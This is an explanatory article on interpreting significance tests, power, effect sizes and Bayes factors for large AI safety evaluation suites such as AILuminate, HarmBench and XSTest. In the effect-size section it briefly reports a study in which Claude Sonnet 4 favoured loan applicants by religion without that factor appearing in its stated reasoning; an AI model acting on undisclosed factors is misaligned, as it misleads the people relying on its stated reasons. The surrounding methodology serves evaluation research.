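# Interpreting Significance Tests on Large AI Safety Evaluation Suites

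## What a safety suite measures and what a significance test asks

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test new models for harmful behaviour before releasing them. Much of this testing uses a suite, a fixed collection of prompts or tasks and a rule for scoring the responses. Each prompt or task is an item, and n is the number of items. The result is usually a percentage, which the developer compares with the result for an older model or a competitor's model, or with a fixed limit.

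Any such percentage depends partly on luck, both in which prompts ended up in the suite and in how the model happened to answer them. The significance test is the standard way to judge whether luck alone could plausibly explain a difference. Students mostly learn it on small experiments in which researchers hope to find an effect, but safety suites can have thousands of items, and the people who use them often hope to find no effect.

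### From prompts to a violation rate

AILuminate, a safety suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends prompts from 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes and privacy, to the system under test and collects one response to each (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). A judge (the human, rule or model that scores responses) then labels each response as violating or nonviolating under a written policy. AILuminate's judge is an ensemble of language models, and people check a small share of its labels. The violation rate is the number of violating responses divided by the total number of responses, so 30 violations in 12,000 responses make a rate of 0.25%.

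HarmBench works in much the same way from the attacker's side. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, use a classifier that outputs 1 if an attack has drawn the harmful behaviour out of the model and 0 if it has not, and the attack success rate is the average of those outputs. StrongREJECT is different. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that a yes-or-no label ignores how useful a response would be to an attacker, and they grade each one:

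score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. A convincing answer with no specifics scores 0.5, whereas a yes-or-no judge would have to score it 0 or 1.

Most suites use the yes-or-no label. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 had a binary proportion as their main or only metric, typically with no confidence interval. The paper recommends calling this figure an "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because "probability" tempts readers to apply the figure to situations that the prompts never covered.

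Two well-known suites measure something else. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses 250 harmless prompts to test whether models refuse too often, so a refusal counts as a failure. *SafetyBench* (2023) consists of multiple-choice questions about safety and is scored by accuracy.

| Suite | Items | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts (plus 200 unsafe ones for contrast) | Refusals of harmless requests |
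| StrongREJECT | 313 | Usefulness of answers to forbidden requests |
| HarmBench | 400 text behaviours (510 with multimodal ones) | Success of attacks |
| AdvBench | 520 | Compliance with harmful requests |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | Correct multiple-choice answers |
| AILuminate, official set | 12,000 | Responses that violate the policy |

AILuminate also has a practice set of 12,000 prompts, and MLCommons now lists more than 24,000 per language, with English and French available. The full SafetyBench has 11,435 questions. But size alone is a poor guide to a suite's worth. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts eight suites, including the first five in the table, on a single scale of statistical power, and warns that they do not estimate the same quantity. For example, the 2,100 questions in the SafetyBench subset cannot replace HarmBench's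 400 behaviours for testing whether a model will help someone commit a crime.

### The two-model example

Suppose a developer has an old model, a new model and a pool of several million prompts. The developer draws 100,000 prompts at random for the old model and, separately, another 100,000 for the new one. Each model answers each of its prompts once. The judge finds 2,000 violating responses from the old model and 2,150 from the new one, which are violation rates of 2.00% and 2.15%. The data are invented, and every suite in the table is much smaller, but Kaur also uses 100,000 as an illustrative ceiling on the size of a feasible benchmark.

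The separate draws keep the arithmetic simple. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible items, and the quantity of interest is the model's average score over that population. For a rate p measured on n independent items, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

and for the difference between two models that answered independent random samples it is

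$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

A developer with one fixed suite would normally give both models the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for every model, so the two sets of scores tend to be positively correlated, and the formula above overstates the uncertainty. In that case, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the item-by-item differences, which usually makes it smaller. The prompts differ in the two-model example, so the formula above applies.

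A significance test assumes that the items are independent and that the judge makes no mistakes. Neither assumption holds for real suites. Souly and colleagues point out that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts are requests for bomb-making instructions, so those items are not independent.

### The vocabulary of the test

A null hypothesis is the statement that a significance test can reject. The usual one here is a point null, which states that the two models have exactly the same violation rate over the whole pool. An interval null allows a small difference, within a stated range around zero, such as 0.2 percentage points either way.

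The standard error measures how far the observed difference would typically be from the true difference if the staff repeatedly drew new sets of prompts. The z-score is the observed difference divided by its standard error. It is used to calculate the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions hold. In the example, the p-value is the probability of a gap of 150 or more violations, in either direction, between two models with identical true violation rates.

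The developer rejects the null if the p-value is at or below the significance level, alpha, which is conventionally 0.05 and should be fixed before the developer sees any data. A false positive (type I error) is a rejection when the models really have equal rates, and alpha is how often this happens in the long run when the rates are equal. A false negative (type II error) is a failure to reject when the rates really differ. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null when there is a real effect of a stated size, so it has to be calculated for a specific effect, such as a doubling of the violation rate or a rise of a tenth.

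A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed value to 1.96 above it. If the staff repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that any one interval contains the true difference.

Effect size is how large the difference is, in percentage points, as a ratio, or in standard deviations. The p-value doesn't measure this, so good reports give both. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which compares how language-model agents behave under different prompt conditions, tests its differences with two-proportion z-tests and also reports that they range from 21 to 57 percentage points. Differences that large clearly matter, but the gap in the two-model example is a small fraction of one point, and it is unclear whether that matters.

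Bayesian methods start from a prior, which is how probable each hypothesis seemed before the test. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, averaging over whatever effect sizes each hypothesis allows. The two combine by multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Say the developer's engineers thought it four times as likely that retraining had left the violation rate alone as that it had changed it. If the data then turned out to be twice as probable under "changed" as under "unchanged", the odds on "unchanged" would fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. The posterior probability, the probability of a hypothesis after the update, would be two thirds for "unchanged". (These odds are for illustration and do not come from the 2,000 and 2,150 violations.)

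### Two misreadings

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, in this case that two models are equally safe, so it cannot also measure how likely that hypothesis is. The most common mistake about p-values is to treat them as that likelihood, so that p = 0.05 would mean a 5% chance that the models are equally safe. Suppose a developer compares 1,000 pairs of model versions at a significance level of 0.05, and 900 of the pairs have truly equal rates. About 45 of those 900 will produce a significant result by chance. If the tests have 50% power, about 50 of the 100 pairs with real differences will produce one as well. So about 45 of the 95 significant results, or 47%, come from pairs with no difference. That proportion depends on how many of the pairs really differ, which the p-value doesn't measure.

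The second mistake, reading a non-significant result as proof that there is no difference, does more damage in safety work. Kaur calculated the power of several suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, at a one-sided significance level of 0.05. The power is 18.7% with HarmBench's 400 items, 22.6% with AdvBench's 520, and still only 59.3% with the 2,100 items in the SafetyBench subset. Achieving 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

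A test can also miss a real increase when the sample is small. If an old model violates policy 0.5% of the time and a new one does so 1% of the time, a test for an increase on 520 independent prompts per model would miss the doubling more than three times in four. The developer could then truthfully report "no significant difference" despite having learned almost nothing. A confidence interval would have revealed the problem, because it would have included both no change and a doubling.

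### Three claims and the side of the test they fall on

Safety reports make at least three different claims with the same kind of data, and they need different tests.

One claim is that the models differ, for example that the new model is safer than the old one or that a defence lowers the success rate of attacks. The ordinary significance test suits this claim because its null hypothesis is a difference of zero, so rejecting the null supports the claim.

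Another claim is that the new model is not meaningfully worse than the old one. This is what a developer usually wants to say about an upgrade meant to provide better coding or longer memory. To test the claim, the developer has to declare a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, before seeing the data. In the two-model example, the new model has 150 more violations, and without a margin nobody can say whether that is acceptable. The ordinary significance test doesn't include a margin, so the developer needs an equivalence or non-inferiority test. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and rejecting it supports the claim.

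The third claim is that a single model's violation rate is below a stated limit. Supporting it requires an upper bound on that rate. Kaur stresses that a suite too small to compare two models can still be large enough for this. If the true violation rate is 1%, 299 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no violations below 5%. The comparison above requires more than ten times as many prompts for each model.

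AILuminate's grades mix these claims on one scale. The top grade, "Excellent", is a claim about a limit, because it requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, which allows 12 violating responses on 12,000 prompts. The other four grades depend on the ratio of the system's rate to a reference system's rate. "Good" covers ratios from 0.5 to 1.5, so it is closer to a claim of no meaningful difference, with a wide margin. Both grades are based on the observed score, and an observed score just inside a boundary is weak evidence that the true rate is inside it too. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error band around a result can span several grades.

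Much of the trouble with significance tests in safety work comes from the claim that nothing has got worse. In a trial of a new drug's benefits, the company must reject the null hypothesis of "no effect" to claim success, so recruiting too few patients mostly hurts its own case. When a developer wants to report that an upgrade did no harm, however, the null hypothesis is "no difference", and the developer gets the desired outcome whenever the test fails to reject it. Anything that lowers power, such as a small suite or a noisy judge, makes that outcome more likely. A judge that catches every real violation but also wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses turns a true violation rate of 1% into an observed rate of about 6%, and more than doubles the standard error.

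Even when acting in good faith, a team with a small budget and a mediocre judge will tend to get reassuring results about its upgrades. Outsiders will also find this hard to notice. Across nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one endpoint with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a binary harm rate, and readers need both to work out the power or the interval. The developer loses this advantage when it claims an improvement, because it must then reject the null, as the drug company must. A very large suite can even put the developer at a disadvantage, because the test may reject the null over a difference too small to matter.

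## How p-values and effect sizes change as items are added

In the two-model example, the new model's violation rate is 0.15 percentage points higher than the old model's, and the standard error of that difference is 0.064 points. The z-score is therefore 2.35, the two-sided p-value is 0.019, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.025 to 0.275 points. By the usual standard, the developer should reject the hypothesis that the two models violate policy equally often. If the developer had found the same two percentages with only 10,000 prompts per model, it would not have rejected that hypothesis.

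### The square-root law

When two models answer n prompts each, the z-score of an observed difference d is

$$z = \frac{d}{SE} = \frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

If the two rates stay the same, adding prompts changes z only through √n. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error and doubles z, and using a hundred times as many multiplies z by ten. In the table, the rates stay at 2.00% and 2.15%.

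| Prompts per model | Standard error (points) | z | p | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.81 | −1.10 to 1.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.46 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.064 | 2.35 | 0.019 | 0.025 to 0.275 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.020 | 7.4 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The top row shows only what the formula gives, since no model can produce 21.5 violations in 1,000 responses. The difference becomes significant at about 69,400 prompts per model. Any other non-zero difference also becomes significant with enough prompts, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

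Real results are less orderly than the table because the observed difference varies from sample to sample. Suppose the true difference is 0.15 points and the developer repeats the 100,000-prompt test many times. In 95% of the repeats, z will fall between 0.39 and 4.31, so p will fall between 0.69 and 0.00002.

The square-root law matters more in practice for language models than for human subjects because extra model responses cost so little. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the example of a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, where going from 100 observations to 1,000 raises the power from about 52% to more than 99.9%.

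A very small p-value can accompany a modest effect. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for details that sway a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning. On 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with a p-value of about 9 × 10⁻⁷. A gap of that size may well matter to a lender or a regulator, but the p-value doesn't measure whether it does. The p-value is so small partly because there were 2,500 pairs.

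### When there is truly no difference

If two models have exactly equal violation rates, adding prompts does not make a low p-value more likely. The observed difference tends to shrink towards zero at the same rate as its standard error. With both true rates at 2%, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 points at 1,000 prompts per model and 0.02 points at a million. The ratio of the difference to its standard error follows a standard normal distribution at any sample size large enough for the normal approximation to work. The p-value is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (approximately, since violations come in whole numbers). About 5% of such tests will give a p-value of 0.05 or less, whether the models answer 1,000 prompts or a million.

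A large suite produces no more false positives than a small one. People who complain that everything is significant in a big enough sample are claiming that the point null is nearly always false. A developer can check the test by running the same model on two separate random draws of prompts, comparing the results, and repeating this many times. If the p-values cluster near zero, the standard error is wrong, most likely because the items are not independent.

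### Whether two models are ever exactly equal

Joseph Berkson, a medical statistician, raised the worry about very large samples in *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test* (1938). The best-known version is in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, by the psychologist Meehl (1967). A physical theory typically predicts a number, so more precise measurement makes it easier to refute, whereas a psychological theory typically predicts only that one group will score higher than another. If no two groups are ever exactly equal, a precise enough experiment will always find a significant difference, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting its direction, so better experiments give a psychological theory weaker support. Meehl's later paper, *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, calls the null hypothesis "quasi-always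 false" and treats tables of significant differences as reflecting little more than statistical power.

The argument applies to language models at least as well. In the two-model example, a model's true violation rate is its average probability of violating policy across several million prompts. Retraining slightly changes nearly all of those probabilities, and the two averages would be equal only if the changes cancelled exactly. Exact equality is plausible only in special cases, such as testing the same model twice.

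Meehl's contrast also applies to developers' claims. Suppose a developer claims that a new defence lowers the success rate of attacks, but the defence only shifts the rate slightly in a random direction. On a huge suite, the developer will get significant support for the claim about half the time. A developer who claims that an upgrade left the violation rate exactly unchanged is in the physicist's position, and a huge suite will almost certainly refute the claim. In Meehl (1990), strong theories that make numerical predictions run this risk of being refuted by a significant result.

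The usual reply is that a test is still useful for finding the direction of a difference. Someone can believe that two models differ and still be unsure which is worse. For any non-zero true difference, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result in the wrong direction at most 2.5% of the time. In the example, the whole confidence interval lies above zero, which is decent evidence that the new model is worse. Responding to Meehl, Swoyer and Monson (1975) trace the dispute to the difference between predicting a direction and predicting a value, which can arise within either psychology or physics.

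The reply is correct but less useful for safety decisions than it seems. Knowing the direction of a difference is enough to choose between two models that are otherwise alike. But a developer who wants to release a better coding model needs to know how much worse its violation rate is, and the upper end of an interval from 0.025 to 0.275 points is eleven times the lower end. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, answered Meehl with a "good-enough principle", a forerunner of tests whose null hypothesis is a range of values instead of exactly zero.

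### How large a difference of 0.15 points is

As the suite grows, the estimated effect size settles around the true value rather than drifting in one direction as a p-value does. An effect size can be expressed in several ways, though, and the same data can look trivial or serious depending on which is used.

| Measure | Two-model example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | 0.15 points | 0.025 to 0.275 |
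| Relative rise | 7.5% | 1.2% to 14% |
| Odds ratio | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Standard deviations (Cohen's d) | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.019 |
| Extra violations in 10 million similar requests | 15,000 | 2,500 to 27,500 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of a violation under the new model by the odds under the old one. It is almost the same as the ratio of the violation rates when violations are rare, but the two differ when violations are common. A rise from 50% to 60% gives a rate ratio of 1.2 and an odds ratio of 1.5.

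Differences in percentage points always look small for rare harms because the rates are small. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% is only 0.01 percentage points, but it doubles the rate. Ratios can make a negligible change look large, since doubling a rate of one in a billion may add no violations that anyone ever sees. If a report gives both rates, readers can calculate the difference and the ratio themselves. The last row of the table is probably the most useful for a decision about release, though it depends on real requests resembling the test prompts. It also counts a mildly rude answer the same as instructions for a weapon if the judge labels both as violating.

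Cohen's d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed treating 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes software for evaluations with up to millions of examples. The software reports d alongside p-values because tests on a large data set can detect differences too small to matter. But Cohen's labels are a poor guide to which differences matter. The difference in the example is one-twentieth the size of a small effect by his convention, yet it means 15,000 more violations.

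The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome mostly reflects how common the outcome is, so one label covers very different changes. Researchers comparing two rates often use a related measure, Cohen's h:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_B} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_A}$$

The same labels apply to Cohen's h, where 0.2 counts as small. A rise from 50% to 60% gives an h of 0.2, but so does a rise from 2% to 5.7%, or from 0.1% to 1.7%, which is a seventeenfold increase. If a model's violation rate doubled from 2% to 4%, h would be 0.12, below the threshold for a small effect.

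These labels affect how many items researchers collect. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a study needs about 393 responses per group to detect an h of 0.20 with 80% power. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) adopts 0.20 as its "minimum clinically meaningful effect" and, using a paired test, arrives at 197 risk-containing conversations per model. The paper had no earlier data on the relevant rates, and 0.20 may be a reasonable choice for an outcome as common as a chatbot's handling of a risky conversation. But if a team used 393 responses per group to study a harm with a 2% rate, the rate would have to nearly triple for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, recommend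 calculating the number of cases from the difference that would matter to patients.

### The smallest detectable difference

That calculation uses the same square-root law. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, the smallest detectable difference is

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta}) \times SE = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE \approx 2.8 \times SE$$

An observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all samples would show a smaller difference and miss significance. Adding 0.84 standard errors to the true difference raises the share of significant samples to 80%.

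Starting from a violation rate of 2%, the smallest rise detectable with 80% power is about 2.2 percentage points with 1,000 prompts per model, 0.59 points with 10,000, 0.18 points with 100,000 and 0.056 points with a million. The observed difference in the two-model example, 0.15 points, is significant even though it is below the smallest detectable difference for its sample size, because smaller differences can still reach significance, with a probability below 80%. If the true difference were 0.15 points, the developer would have a 65% chance of a significant result with 100,000 prompts per model and would need about 142,000 for an 80% chance.

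Solving the formula for n gives the number of items that each model must answer:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires 4,670 prompts per model, the figure Kaur gives for a two-sided test. XSTest, with 250 prompts, has only 14.9% power to detect that halving, even less than HarmBench and AdvBench. Power depends on the assumed harm rate as well as the number of items, and reductions in common harms are much easier to detect. If the starting rate is 8%, half of the eight suites Kaur reviewed have enough power to detect a halving.

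Because δ is squared, detecting a somewhat smaller effect takes many more items. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a planned study of how often safety judges flip their verdicts beyond the roughly 5% that change between plain reruns. Detecting an excess of 5 percentage points takes about 185 items, and detecting an excess of 3 points takes 477.

Extra answers to the same prompts help only up to a point. Miller splits the variance into a part that comes from which questions are in the suite, ω², and a part that comes from randomness in each model's answers, σ². If models A and B answer each question K_A and K_B times, then

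$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

In Miller's example of 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. With the same inputs, no number of repeats could bring it below about 6.6 points, because repeats don't reduce ω², the variance across questions in the difference between the two models' expected scores.

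### What happens with too few items

Whether a small sample is a problem depends on the size of the effect. With about 252 results for each model under each prompt condition, *Mind the GAP* could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points. Most of its effects were large enough, and 16 of its 18 planned comparisons were significant after correction for the number of tests. With about 84 results per condition, 13 of those 16 stayed significant, and the three that did not had the smallest effects. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) is a pilot study of how a language model's stored memories drift when another model takes over. In one comparison on 172 items, the smallest detectable difference on the drift score was about 0.033, but the observed difference was 0.009. The paper estimates that detecting an effect that small would take 10 to 15 times as many items, and concludes that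 its null result could mean either that there is no true effect or that the effect is too small to detect.

A small sample also distorts the results that do reach significance. Suppose the true difference is 0.15 points and the developer tests only 1,000 prompts per model. The power is under 6%. A significant result requires an observed difference of at least 1.25 points, so any significant estimate is at least eight times too large. About a quarter of the significant results will also have the wrong sign, suggesting that the new model is safer. These errors still occur in at most 2.5% of all tests, but they make up a large share of the significant results because so few tests reach significance.

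Small suites have limited published comparisons of leading models. In 2024, Guan and colleagues reported that o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, resisted more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and refused fewer harmless requests than existing models. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) re-examined the comparison with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two public suites, estimating the counts from the pixels of a published figure.

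| Suite | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313 prompts) | 274 | 247 | 2.90 | 0.004 |
| XSTest (250 prompts) | 232 | 222 | 1.55 | 0.12 |

The claim needs both improvements, so these two suites alone cannot support it. They also don't show that the models refuse harmless requests equally often, because the 95% interval for the XSTest difference runs from about 1 point in Claude's favour to 9 points in o1's. The same percentages on about 400 prompts would have been significant. Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired test might have been more sensitive, but it would need item-by-item results. Beyer and colleagues stress that the original finding still stands, because Guan and colleagues also used larger internal data sets. However, when people judged the StrongREJECT responses, the scores were 92% and 90% (p = 0.38), and adding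 prompts would not settle this disagreement between judges.

Many researchers use even fewer items. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used subsets of 40, 50 or 100 prompts, often with little explanation of how the researchers chose them. With 40 prompts and a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval extends about 15 percentage points in each direction.

### Rare violations and the normal approximation

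All these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on simulated benchmarks with known true success rates. With 100 items, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

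That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and coverage can be lower for rare harms. If the true violation rate is 2%, a model has a 13% chance of producing no violations in 100 prompts. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width and misses the true rate. The interval will therefore contain the true rate at most 87% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p̂ is

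$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 2 violations in 100 responses, the normal formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, and a negative violation rate is impossible. The Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. The upper end matters most for safety, and here the normal formula understates it by more than two points.

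Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of examples, and they deliberately avoid naming a cut-off. For rare harms, its reliability depends more on the number of violations than on the number of items. The normal interval extends below zero whenever a model produces one, two or three violations, whether in 100 or 10,000 responses. Bowyer and colleagues also warn that large benchmarks often consist of small sub-tasks that need to be analysed separately. A system with 30 violations on AILuminate's official set would have only two or three in a typical hazard category, so the normal formula would be unreliable for most categories.

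## How Bayes factors and posteriors change as items are added

The difference in the two-model example is significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.019), but a Bayesian analysis of the same counts can favour equal rates, depending on the prior. Under one common default prior, the data favour equal rates by about 20 to 1, whereas under a prior concentrated on smaller differences they favour unequal rates by about 2 to 1.

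If the p-value stays the same as items are added, the Bayes factor in favor of the null hypothesis grows without limit. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, after the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the statistician Dennis Lindley.

### A bag of ten balls

The statistician Jack Good explained the effect without using a prior. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) gives a simple version of his example. A bag holds ten balls, some white and some black, and the null hypothesis is that there are five of each. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back.

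Suppose 120 of 200 draws are white. The p-value is about 0.006, and the share of white balls, 60%, is what a bag with six white balls would produce on average. Now suppose 9,690 of 19,000 draws are white. The p-value is again about 0.006, but the share is only 51%. That result is surprising if the bag has five white balls but far more surprising if it has any other number, so rejecting the null would mean choosing a worse explanation.

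A violation rate can take any value between 0 and 1, so some alternative value will always fit the data at least as well as the null does. The Bayes factor uses the average fit of all the alternatives, weighted by the prior. As the sample grows, a smaller share of the alternatives lies close to the observed rate, so the average fit falls.

### Deriving the Bayes factor

Lindley's version has n independent measurements from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ, and the null hypothesis is that the mean θ equals a stated value θ₀. In a safety suite, each measurement could be the difference between two models' scores on one item, with θ₀ equal to zero. The z-score is

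$$z = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\bar{x} - \theta_0)}{\sigma}$$

Under the null, z follows a standard normal distribution, as before.

The alternative hypothesis needs a prior for θ. Here it is a normal distribution centred on θ₀ with standard deviation tσ, so t is the prior scale in units of one measurement's standard deviation. Under the alternative, the observed mean has variance t²σ² + σ²/n, where the first term comes from the prior and the second from sampling. Dividing this by σ²/n gives the variance of z, which is 1 + nt².

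The Bayes factor for the null is the ratio of the two densities at the observed z. With φ for the standard normal density,

$$BF_{01} = \frac{\phi(z)}{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+nt^2}}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+nt^2}}\right)} = \sqrt{1+nt^2}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{nt^2}{1+nt^2}\right)$$

Once nt² is large, the exponential term depends almost entirely on z. At z = 1.96 it settles at about 0.146, while the square root keeps growing with n. With t = 1, the Bayes factor already slightly favors the null at 42 items, and the table shows how it changes as more items are added. Every row has a p-value of 0.05, and the posterior assumes even prior odds.

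| Items | Observed mean (standard deviations) | Bayes factor for the null | Posterior of the null | z needed for a Bayes factor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 15 | 0.94 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 46 | 0.98 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 146 | 0.99 | 3.7 |

Much of the pattern arises because, as the second column shows, the observed mean gets closer to zero when z is held at 1.96 and n grows. At 100,000 items the mean is 0.006 standard deviations, which would be only mildly surprising under the null. Under the alternative with t = 1, z would usually be in the hundreds, and it would fall within 1.96 of zero only about 0.5% of the time. Jeffreys described this comparison as a choice between two coincidences, in which we adopt the hypothesis that requires the less remarkable one.

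### Jeffreys, Lindley and the node of Venus

Jeffreys wrote to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1934 that he was bothered by the habit of keeping a term in an equation whenever it exceeded "some arbitrary multiple of its standard error". A year later he published his first Bayes factors. One of them compares two proportions, so it fits the two-model example directly. If x and x′ are the numbers of violations, y and y′ the numbers of harmless responses, and every violation rate is equally probable beforehand, the Bayes factor for equal rates in large samples is approximately

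$$\sqrt{\frac{N\,n_1 n_2}{2\pi\,(x+x')(y+y')}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\right)$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes and N is their sum. For 2,000 and 2,150 violations in 100,000 responses each, it comes to about 39 to 1 in favour of equal rates.

Jeffreys also tabulated how large a difference had to be before the data stopped favouring equality. The required difference rises from about 1.6 standard errors with 40 observations per sample to about 3.2 with 100,000. He concluded that no constant multiple of the standard error could serve as a threshold for significance.

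Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) made the conflict famous. He pointed out that a result could be significant at the 5% level while the null had a posterior probability of 95%. He credited Jeffreys with noticing the difference but thought Jeffreys had not emphasised it. Wagenmakers and Ly disagree, quoting from 16 articles and two books published between 1935 and 1957 to show that the point was central to Jeffreys's method.

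Jeffreys did play down the practical consequences, writing that opposite decisions would be "very rare". By 1937 he had come across only one case, which concerned the node of Venus, a point that fixes the orientation of the planet's orbit. In 12,319 observations, the node's motion differed from the value predicted by Einstein's theory by 3.5 standard errors (a p-value of about 0.0004), but Jeffreys's Bayes factor was about 6 in favour of the theory. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had already dismissed the discrepancy as chance because it was one of 15 quantities examined. When Jeffreys asked Fisher about it, Fisher deferred to Eddington on the astronomy but added that a p-value of 0.006, the figure after allowing for all 15, was ordinarily small enough to claim significance.

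Jeffreys and Lindley also compared the p-value with different quantities. Jeffreys matched a p-value of 0.05 to a Bayes factor of 1, where the data favour neither hypothesis, and found that the two thresholds roughly agreed at ordinary sample sizes. Lindley compared the p-value with the posterior probability of the null, which makes the gap between the two approaches look much larger.

### A hundred million trials

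The best-known real data set of this kind comes from research on psychokinesis, the supposed power to influence objects by thought. In 1987, Jahn and colleagues reported experiments in which a subject tried to influence an electronic random event generator. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues, 2017) gives the totals as 52,263,470 successes in 104,490,000 trials. The null hypothesis is a success rate of exactly 50%. The observed rate was 50.018%, which is 3.6 standard errors above the null and gives a p-value of about 0.0003.

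Under a uniform prior, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally probable. Averaged over that prior, every possible count of successes is also equally probable, so the observed count has a probability of about 1 in 104 million. Its probability under the null is about 1 in 8.8 million, which gives a Bayes factor of about 12 in favor of the null. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) cites the same Bayes factor from the philosopher Jan Sprenger, but gives the p-value as 0.003, which is ten times too large.

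Ormerod and colleagues use a different standard prior, which puts less weight near 50% and more near 0 and 100%. Their result corresponds to about 19 to 1 for the null. But both priors are odd descriptions of psychokinesis. The uniform prior assigns a probability of one half to success rates below 25% or above 75%, and effects that large would be detectable in far fewer than a hundred million trials.

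A believer would more plausibly expect a small effect. With a normal prior centred on 50%, the same data favour psychokinesis by about 3.4 to 1 if the standard deviation is one percentage point, and by 33 to 1 if it is 0.1 points. Even the larger figure should persuade few people, because the prior odds matter too. Someone who began at a million to one against psychokinesis would still be at about 30,000 to 1 against it. A biased machine would produce the same excess of successes, and neither hypothesis allows for such a bias.

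### Larger samples and wider priors

The psychokinesis example mixes the effects of a huge sample and a wide uniform prior. In the formula, the number of items n and the prior scale t appear only in the product nt², so if z is fixed, multiplying n by 100 changes the Bayes factor exactly as much as multiplying t by ten.

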